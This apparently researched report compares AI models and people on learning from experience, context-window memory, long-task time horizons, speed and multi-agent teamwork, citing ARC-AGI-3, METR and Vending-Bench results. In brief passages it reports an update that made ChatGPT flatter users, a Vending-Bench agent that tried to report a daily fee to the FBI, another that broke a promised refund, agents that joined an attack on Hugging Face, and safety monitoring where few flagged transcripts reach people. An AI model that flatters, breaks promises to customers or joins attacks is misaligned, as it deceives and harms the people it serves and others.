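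*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes small video games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, people solve 100% of the games only when their results are pooled.

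The score depends on how many actions the player takes. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula that the official scoring software uses for each completed level:

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

where *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the number taken by a typical first-time human player who finished the level. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, but the accompanying text also gives 115% as the maximum.) A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level, and an unfinished level counts as zero. Later levels have more weight, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total.

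The test counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points, so the test measures how much experience a model needs, not how much computation it uses.

In March 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

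The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and passes on only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense it when it gets too long. OpenAI had pointed out the difference in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could retain its reasoning, while no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, the official software had discarded that reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up, without special settings for any company, makes the comparison fair.

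Both positions are reasonable. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test, because people keep their train of thought between moves. Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that the main obstacle was failing to retain reasoning from one move to the next.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
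|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped the model a lot when it had to reconstruct its understanding from notes, but made almost no difference when it could keep what it had already worked out. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, presumably with the Provider Adapter. The average reduction was 51.7% per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while people can finish most of the games in a few minutes.

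By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores of 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The table doesn't list the harness, but it gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, so these scores should be compared with Astra's 99.9%, not with 62.7%. Smaller and cheaper models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

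Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier set of static puzzles, also rose quickly. Leading models scored under 5% when it appeared in 2025, and the winner of that year's competition reached 24%. In 2026, Margondai and colleagues still cited it as one of the areas where the human advantage was more durable. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026, and GPT-6.2 has since reached 95.8%.

High scores may partly reflect practice. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers' training data had come to include many puzzles like those in the first two versions of the benchmark, whether deliberately or not. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. The puzzles use this numbering, but the prompt had not mentioned it. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3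 deliberately differ from the 25 public ones, which makes such practice harder, but outsiders do not know how many similar games the newest models practised on. The human players had no such preparation for these games, though many had presumably played other video games.

The foundation argued in March that models can reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where their answers can be checked during training, and that highly efficient adaptation was still well out of reach. Six months later, Astra was learning hidden games in fewer moves than people. Either the foundation underestimated the models, or the games had become one of the fields it described. According to Live Science, ARC Prize also cautions that closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. In a laboratory, for example, the same action can give different results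 on different days, and it may take a week to find out whether it worked.

Even with these reservations, the results change what the 24 trillion words imply about how models learn. Training uses an enormous number of examples once, and a well-trained model can then learn some new tasks from very few. But the model doesn't retain what it learns this way. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning, but those lessons last only until the game ends. The model starts each new game from its weights, without the experience a person would bring from playing twenty earlier games.

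### Spread to other copies

A surgeon who perfects a technique has to teach it to colleagues, who then have to practise it. Copies of a model share its weights, so one update reaches all of them at once. In a 2023 forecast for 2030, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt considered what would happen if copies also learned from their own work. Each copy would calculate how its experience should change the weights, and a central server would average the changes and send the result to every copy.

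A million copies of a model, each learning at human speed, would gather a million days of experience each day, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded down to 2,500. He based the figure of a million copies on two estimates. He projected that a company that had trained such a model would own enough chips to run about 1.5 million copies at human speed. He also estimated that ChatGPT's users in January 2023 were requesting about 50,000 person-days of text every day, and thought that a twentyfold increase, to a million, was plausible.

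Much of this experience would be redundant, since a million copies answering similar questions learn many of the same things. Sam McCandlish and colleagues had measured a version of this effect in 2018. When a model learns from *B* examples at a time, the number of updates *S* and the total number of examples *E* that it needs to reach a given level are roughly

*S* = *S*<sub>min</sub>(1 + *B*\*/*B*) and *E* = *E*<sub>min</sub>(1 + *B*/*B*\*),

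where *B*\* is a critical batch size that depends on the task. At the critical size, training needs twice the minimum of each. At ten times that size it needs only 1.1 times the minimum number of updates, but 11 times the minimum number of examples. Adding copies beyond that point mostly adds repetition, and no number of copies can reduce the updates below *S*<sub>min</sub>, which have to happen one after another.

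Steinhardt knew of this limit but argued that it would rarely matter, because developers routinely train on batches of millions. At his figure of 500 tokens a minute, however, a million copies would produce about 720 billion tokens a day. The server could divide these into many smaller batches and update the weights repeatedly overnight, but all the experience would have come from copies with the previous day's skills, so a lesson that builds on an earlier one would have to wait another day. Some feedback also takes much longer than a day to arrive. If a million copies each advised a patient today, tonight's updates could not include whether those patients were healthy a year later.

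The 2,500 years therefore measure how much experience the copies collect, and most of it would be worth less than successive years in one career. Parallel experience is most useful for rare events. If a complication affects one patient in 100,000, most doctors will never see it, but a million copies with one patient each would see about ten cases in a day.

Companies already do this on a limited scale. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes software for programmers, reported that it was retraining one of its models several times a day. The model suggests edits to code, and Cursor trains it on users' decisions to accept or reject them. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The task suits the method unusually well, because users respond within seconds and the company receives over 400 million requests a day.

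Copies can also pass on lessons as text, even to models with different weights. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won every level of the 25 public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. These are a software company's own figures, and ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress. The manuals covered the same games that Gemini played, so the result is evidence of teaching more than of independent learning.

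Model updates can spread mistakes as fast as improvements. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. ChatGPT began to flatter people and agree with them excessively, and OpenAI thought the ratings had contributed. It started withdrawing the update three days after the release, but by then the change had reached users around the world. A teacher who picks up a bad habit passes it on to one class at a time.

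## Working memory, fatigue and long tasks

During a long project, a person holds about four chunks in working memory and can retrieve the rest from long-term memory for months. A model in use has only its context window and what training left in its weights. The largest windows hold a million tokens or more. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person over 50 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The window is therefore far larger than human working memory, but its size alone overstates the model's advantage, because the model can fail to use a sentence that is in its window.

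### What a model can do with a million tokens

Attention, the operation that mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one, gives each earlier token a share, and the shares add up to one. In a simplified case with one relevant token and *n* irrelevant ones, the relevant token's share is

*w* = *e*<sup>*a*</sup>/(*e*<sup>*a*</sup> + *n*),

where *a* is the margin by which it outscores the others. At a margin of 10, the relevant token gets 69% of the attention among 10,000 others, but only 2% among a million. Real models run many such calculations in every layer, and training can widen the margin, so accuracy need not fall this steeply. But the longer the text, the more the relevant part has to stand out.

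How much this matters depends on the task. In the easiest test, a model must find one odd sentence hidden in a long text. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro found such sentences more than 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. The question in these tests usually shares words with the hidden sentence, which makes the sentence easier to find. In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested models without those shared words. One of their hidden sentences had a character living next to the Semper Opera House, and the question was who had been to Dresden. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

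Combining scattered facts is harder. In 2024 Yuri Kuratov and colleagues hid short statements about who had picked up an object, and where that person then went, in the text of long books. To locate the object, a model had to find several statements and put them in order. The researchers concluded that popular models effectively used only 10% to 20% of their context windows.

Models also have trouble keeping track of values that change. Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to a set of named values and asked only for the latest value of each. Although the right answers came just before the question, accuracy fell towards zero as the updates accumulated, because the models gave outdated values. Telling them to ignore the earlier values helped little. Psychologists call this proactive interference, and people experience it too, for example when they look for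 their car where they parked it yesterday instead of where they parked it today.

Researchers have also tested models on the *n*-back task, a standard measure of human working memory. The subject sees a series of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. Dongyu Gong and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT got worse as *n* rose, much as people do, even though every letter was still in its context window. Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis later argued that weaker models partly misunderstood the task or drifted into a different one. A low score may therefore reflect something other than limited working memory.

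Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced, and scores have risen quickly. In one of OpenAI's tests, a long conversation contains eight identical requests, such as for a poem about a particular animal, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. For conversations of up to a million tokens, Anthropic reported a score of 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released about four months later, in February 2026. An agent can avoid much of the difficulty by storing changing values in a file or a program, as an accountant uses a ledger, but it still has to recognise which values to record and remember to look them up.

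### Fatigue and long sessions

Human performance declines over time even on tasks that demand almost no memory. Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and responded to an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, and between 26% and 28% in each later half-hour of a two-hour watch. Alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests prevented the decline.

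Evidence on long shifts is less consistent. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues found in 2004 that hospital interns made 36% more serious medical errors on a schedule with shifts of at least 24 hours than on one without them. In a larger trial in 2020, doctors made serious errors more often on the schedule *without* the long shifts. Each doctor had more patients on that schedule, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this.

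A model has no state that corresponds to fatigue. Its weights are the same at the thousandth step as at the first. Sotala suggested that even a digital copy of a human mind, which could tire, might be replaced by a snapshot taken when it was rested. But each new step in a session depends on the text so far, which can get worse as it accumulates old plans, error messages and superseded values that compete with relevant material.

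The text also comes to include the model's own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of these mistakes by giving models a complete plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that they only had to look up numbers and add them to a running total. The models were more likely to make a mistake when their context already contained mistakes from earlier turns. Larger models were no less susceptible, but reasoning before each answer reduced the effect. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text predicts more errors when the text so far is full of them.

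Starting a new instance removes the clutter and the mistakes, but also everything the session had worked out. Notes or an automatic summary can preserve some of that, but a single omitted constraint may send the new instance in the wrong direction. The benefit of starting again therefore depends a good deal on what information the new instance receives. Hospitals face a similar trade-off at shift changes, when a rested doctor takes over patients she has never met. Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23% after nine hospitals introduced a structured handover method.

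### Performance over longer periods

Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, tests whether an agent can stay on course while running a simulated vending machine, which involves ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each action is easy, but Margondai and colleagues report that every model tested fell into failure loops in some runs and could not recover. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then treated the $2 daily fee as a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI.

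The timing of these collapses had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, which is evidence against lack of space as the main cause. In many cases, the agent misread something small, such as assuming a delivery had arrived on its due date, and then built on the mistake. This looks more like the effect Sinha and colleagues measured, although Vending-Bench was not designed to separate the two causes.

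Later models derail much less. Andon Labs, the company that created the test, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year in a revised version of the test. Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader, had reached about $5,500. Opus 4.6 kept the business going for the year, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make around $63,000. The model also promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, a failing that has little to do with memory.

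In a comparison published in 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues found that AI agents outperformed human experts at two hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. People narrowly led the best agents at eight hours and were still ahead at 32. However, the 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, with only the best attempt counting. The human experts each had eight hours per attempt, so their total represented four attempts. The results are good evidence that people made better use of additional time than the agents of 2024 did, but much weaker evidence about how either would perform over 32 continuous hours.

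### METR's time horizons

The most widely used measure of long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the organisation observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks, some taking seconds and others many hours. They then gave the same tasks to models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per model on each task, followed by a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time. The curve has the form

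success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* determines how steeply success falls. Because *t* is a person's time, a model with a 16-hour horizon may itself need far less than 16 hours for such tasks.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, but a correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at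 the time.

METR published new results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks are much longer than the old ones, but the time a person would need is only an estimate for at least some of them, so a horizon of a week is less certain than one of an hour.

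METR also added tasks that require judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers evidently doesn't guarantee competence at equally long tasks without them.

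The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), doubling times changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis. But a systematic error in human times as large as the typical variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for models as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

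Figures from actual workplaces are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. These figures imply a 50% horizon of only a few hours at OpenAI.

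Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overestimate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also gives reason for caution, reporting that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from the organisation's own work. But workplace success rates may understate progress, because staff may give agents harder assignments as the agents improve. In OpenAI's figures, success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Naam's argument works better as an objection to forecasting unsupervised work from a benchmark horizon than as evidence that the underlying improvement is an illusion.

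### The constant-failure-rate model

If an agent can do a day's work, it is not obvious why it can't do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that failing any one of them ruins the whole, and that the chance of failure is the same for every minute a person would need. Success then falls with task length as radioactivity falls with time:

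success = 0.5<sup>*t*/*T*<sub>50</sub></sup>,

where *T*<sub>50</sub> is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

The horizon at any other success rate *p* is *T*<sub>*p*</sub> = *T*<sub>50</sub> × ln *p*/ln 0.5, which follows from setting the formula equal to *p* and taking logarithms. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives the following horizons.

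| Required success rate | Fraction of the 50% horizon | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 14 minutes |

Under this model, small improvements in per-step accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

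Ord found that the formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two, but that it fitted people less well. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Ord pointed out that the data mixed people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

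Claude Mythos Preview does not fit the formula well either. METR put its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes and its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, a ratio of 0.19 or less, where the formula gives 0.32. The model fails more often on tasks of three to five hours than the formula would predict from its performance on very long tasks. OpenAI's workplace figures depart from the formula in the same direction. Agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours. Squaring that rate gives 21% for tasks twice as long, but the agents succeeded on 35%.

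One reading is that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task, perhaps because most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start. Ord adopted this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data that used a curve with a second parameter, *k*. This parameter equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls. Estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for agents, compared with about 0.37 for people. On the same curve, Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a *k* of 0.69 or less. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

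The misfit could also come from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of all tasks and 32 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 45% on eight-hour tasks and 36% on sixteen-hour tasks, well above the 20% expected from squaring 45%, although its failure rate is constant within each task. An agent with a jagged capability profile would produce this pattern, because tasks that take a person the same time would vary greatly in difficulty for the agent. Nguyen and Fithian found support for such differences in METR's data. A model's repeated runs on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

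Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. If success follows METR's curve and the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Mythos Preview, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Two runs will both succeed a quarter of the time if the model has a 50% chance on every task of a given length, but half the time if it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others.

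Using this difference to separate variation between tasks from changes within them, Zhao found no clear evidence in METR's public data that any model's failure rate falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in the older data, the results suggested that the rate rises during at least part of a task. In the newer data, the result depended on whether people had been timed on the tasks. A rising rate would be consistent with mistakes causing further mistakes, but the same figures could arise if difficulty increases with task length faster for models than for people. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to stop the same task at several lengths and run each version repeatedly.

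Knowing whether failures become more or less frequent as a session goes on would help developers decide how to run long tasks. If they become more frequent, restarting the agent often, with good notes, should help. If they become less frequent, each restart returns the agent to the stage when failures are most frequent. Knowing this would also help researchers estimate horizons at very high success rates, which are far more uncertain than those at 50%. Ord notes that the curve with the parameter *k* gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that both curves fit the data about equally well.

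## Speed, copies and parallel work

One person can't shorten a long task much by doing two parts of it at once. In the standard experiment, which Harold Pashler reviewed in 1994, a person hears a tone, sees a letter a fraction of a second later, and has to respond to each as fast as possible. The shorter the gap, the longer the person takes to respond to the letter. When the gap is very short, showing the letter 100 milliseconds sooner hardly makes the response come any earlier. Pashler concluded that people can perceive one thing while dealing with another, but can usually choose only one response at a time. Eric Schumacher and colleagues found in 2001 that practice nearly removed the delay for some people, though only on very simple tasks.

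Alternating between tasks also makes people perform worse. In 1995 Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed people a letter and a digit together and had them classify the letter twice, then the digit twice, and so on. People were slower and made more mistakes just after each switch, even though they knew it was coming. More time to prepare reduced the effect but did not remove it.

A model can work on a thousand tasks at once by running as a thousand instances. Each instance works on one task and has no information about the others' work unless software passes it on. How fast one instance writes, how many instances are running and how well they work together are therefore separate quantities, and a high figure for one is no evidence about the other two.

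### How fast one instance writes

People read about 240 words a minute. Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues found in 1999 that computer users typed 33 words a minute when copying a text and 19 when composing one. For his 2023 forecast, Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at about 370 words a minute. At 60 tokens a second, an ordinary rate for large commercial models in 2025, an instance writes 2,700 words a minute, about 11 times as fast as a person reads and 140 times as fast as a person composes. Smaller models on specialised chips are much faster. In August 2025 the chipmaker Cerebras reported 3,000 tokens a second, which is 135,000 words a minute, for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B.

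These rates leave out the wait before the first word. *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports a wait of 108 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It is probably that long because these models always reason before they answer. A person could answer a simple question sooner, but the wait hardly matters for a 1,000-word memo. At 60 tokens a second, the model would finish the memo in a little over two minutes, including the wait, while a person composing 19 words a minute would need 53 minutes.

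Measuring speed in words also overstates models' advantage, because they tend to use more words than a person would for the same thought. A fast instance saves time only on thinking and writing, so an agent still has to wait if a program takes an hour to run.

### How many instances can run

Running many copies of a model at once is efficient partly because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, which often takes longer than the calculation itself. Providers therefore read the weights once and calculate the next token for many sessions together. Spreading a model over more chips makes each session faster but uses the chips less efficiently. Steinhardt estimates that a company could exchange 125 copies for one that runs 25 times as fast, but would lose four-fifths of its total output.

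Steinhardt forecast that by 2030 the computing power used to train one leading model could instead do 1.8 million years of human work. He started from GPT-3, whose training took as much computation as generating 900 billion tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would need about 3,400 years to produce that many. He projected that training runs would grow 33,000-fold by 2030. Part of that growth would go into larger models, which need more computation per token, so the years of work would grow only with the square root of that figure, about 180-fold. He multiplied the result by four because GPT-3 was larger than was efficient for the computation used to train it. This gave about 2.5 million years, which he lowered to 1.8 million after considering shortages of training text and possible gains in efficiency. His 25th and 75th percentile estimates were 400,000 and 10 million years.

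These years count every hour, including nights and weekends, so they equal nearly 8 million working years of 2,000 hours each. The forecast also depends on how fast people think. Steinhardt used 380 words a minute, from a study of the abbreviated phrases in which people talk to themselves. In the same study, the rate was about 4,200 words a minute when those phrases were expanded into full sentences, which would cut the forecast to roughly 160,000 years. Steinhardt also suggested that the copies could finish the work in 2.4 months by running at five times human speed. By his figures, that would take six times as many chips as a training run of 1.2 years, the longest he assumed.

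Actual counts of running copies are rare. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is 2% of the 1.5 million copies that Steinhardt projected for 2030, but it excludes the copies serving Anthropic's customers and counts running sessions rather than workers. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month. If those were nearly all the decisions on the platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds, and probably spent much of the time in between reasoning or waiting for programs to finish.

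### The part of a job that nobody can divide

Sotala applied Amdahl's law to digital minds. Under this law, if instances can divide 90% of a job among themselves, ten of them finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand about 9.9 times as fast, and a million just under ten times as fast.

The law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that the part they can divide grows while the rest stays about constant. If a thousand instances survey scientific papers in one hour, including six minutes in which a single instance plans the work and combines the results, one instance would need about 900 hours to do the same survey. A thousand copies are therefore equivalent to ten workers or nine hundred, depending on whether their user wants one result sooner or many more results.

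At Anthropic, human attention now limits how much parallel work can be checked. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review is the company's new bottleneck. In the company's safety monitoring, Raj reports, software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts for further review every week and passes about 50 of them to people. Delegating more of the checking to instances removes the delay, but the checks are then only as good as the instances' judgement.

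Researchers disagree about how much AI research would speed up if labour were faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a five-fold speed-up of labour would be enough. Amdahl's formula also works for faster workers, with *n* as the speed-up. In this simple version, the two estimates imply that labour takes up 51% and 62.5% of the time, respectively, and the rest goes on things like waiting for experiments. Even infinitely fast labour would then speed up progress by a factor of only 2.1 or 2.7. The Redwood paper expects a 40-fold speed-up to do much more than double the pace, which makes sense if researchers with abundant labour would change how they work, for example by planning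 each expensive experiment more carefully.

### Teams of agents

Instances that share a job also have to exchange information, which takes time and introduces mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team design and task. In the simplest design, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the other three, the agents debated each other, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less.

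The effect of using a team depended almost entirely on the task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63.1% on average and single agents 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the agent that did the crafting had immediate access to both. Across all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

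Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents tended to bring little gain or a loss. This result held up best under the researchers' statistical checks. Single agents averaged 52.2% on repairing real software, and all four team designs did slightly worse.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' work. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller. Teams whose members worked separately failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4% that single agents failed. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures of coordination, the growth of errors no longer predicted performance by itself.

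Larger teams spent much more effort on coordination. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average to finish a task, and a team with a coordinator took 27.7. The number of turns rose roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7, which implies about 157 turns for a team of ten, one more than the largest teams in the study. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did best with fewer.

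A fixed budget is the right test for someone deciding how to spend a given amount of computing power. It is less informative about an organisation that can add more, because each new agent then brings its own budget. The researchers also used models from 2025 and gave them all the same instructions, without tuning these to each design.

Later work gives a reason why dividing a fixed budget often fails. An agent working alone has the full context *C*, and a colleague receives only a message *M* based on it. If *Y* is the right answer and *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

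*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

because a summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested what follows from this on questions that require combining several facts. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of tokens to think with. Except at the smallest budget, which was too small for useful reasoning, single agents did best or tied for best.

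The standard for a tie was lenient, since it required only overlapping confidence intervals. On one set of questions with a budget of 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 60% right alone and 66% when two copies debated. This exception may have arisen because Gemini did not keep strictly to its budget, and teams, which called the model several times, produced more visible reasoning than single agents did.

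The inequality also assumes that the single agent makes full use of its context. Models often fail to do this with long texts, and Tran and Kiela argue that teams can then match or outperform a single agent. The benefit of giving each instance a short, clean extract may outweigh the loss of information. Teams should therefore be most useful when the material is too long for one instance to use well and is easy to split into parts.

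In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. Eight people form 28 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern when agents built applications together. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and beyond that size coordination overhead dominated. Because this measures only token use, a larger team might still finish sooner or produce better software. Eight isn't a general limit either, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

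Some research projects also suit teams of agents. In April 2026 Anthropic described nine agents that worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, running experiments and sharing their findings in a forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. The agents had about ten times as many hours as two people working a normal week, but could fit them into less than four days by working in parallel. Running a single agent for all 800 hours would have shown how much the sharing contributed.

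### Why copies are not independent experts

When several human experts reach the same conclusion separately, each one adds confidence, because they trained in different places and tend to make different mistakes. This reasoning works less well for models, even those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one that tested agent teams) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer.

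| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and more accurate models also did, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced a connection.

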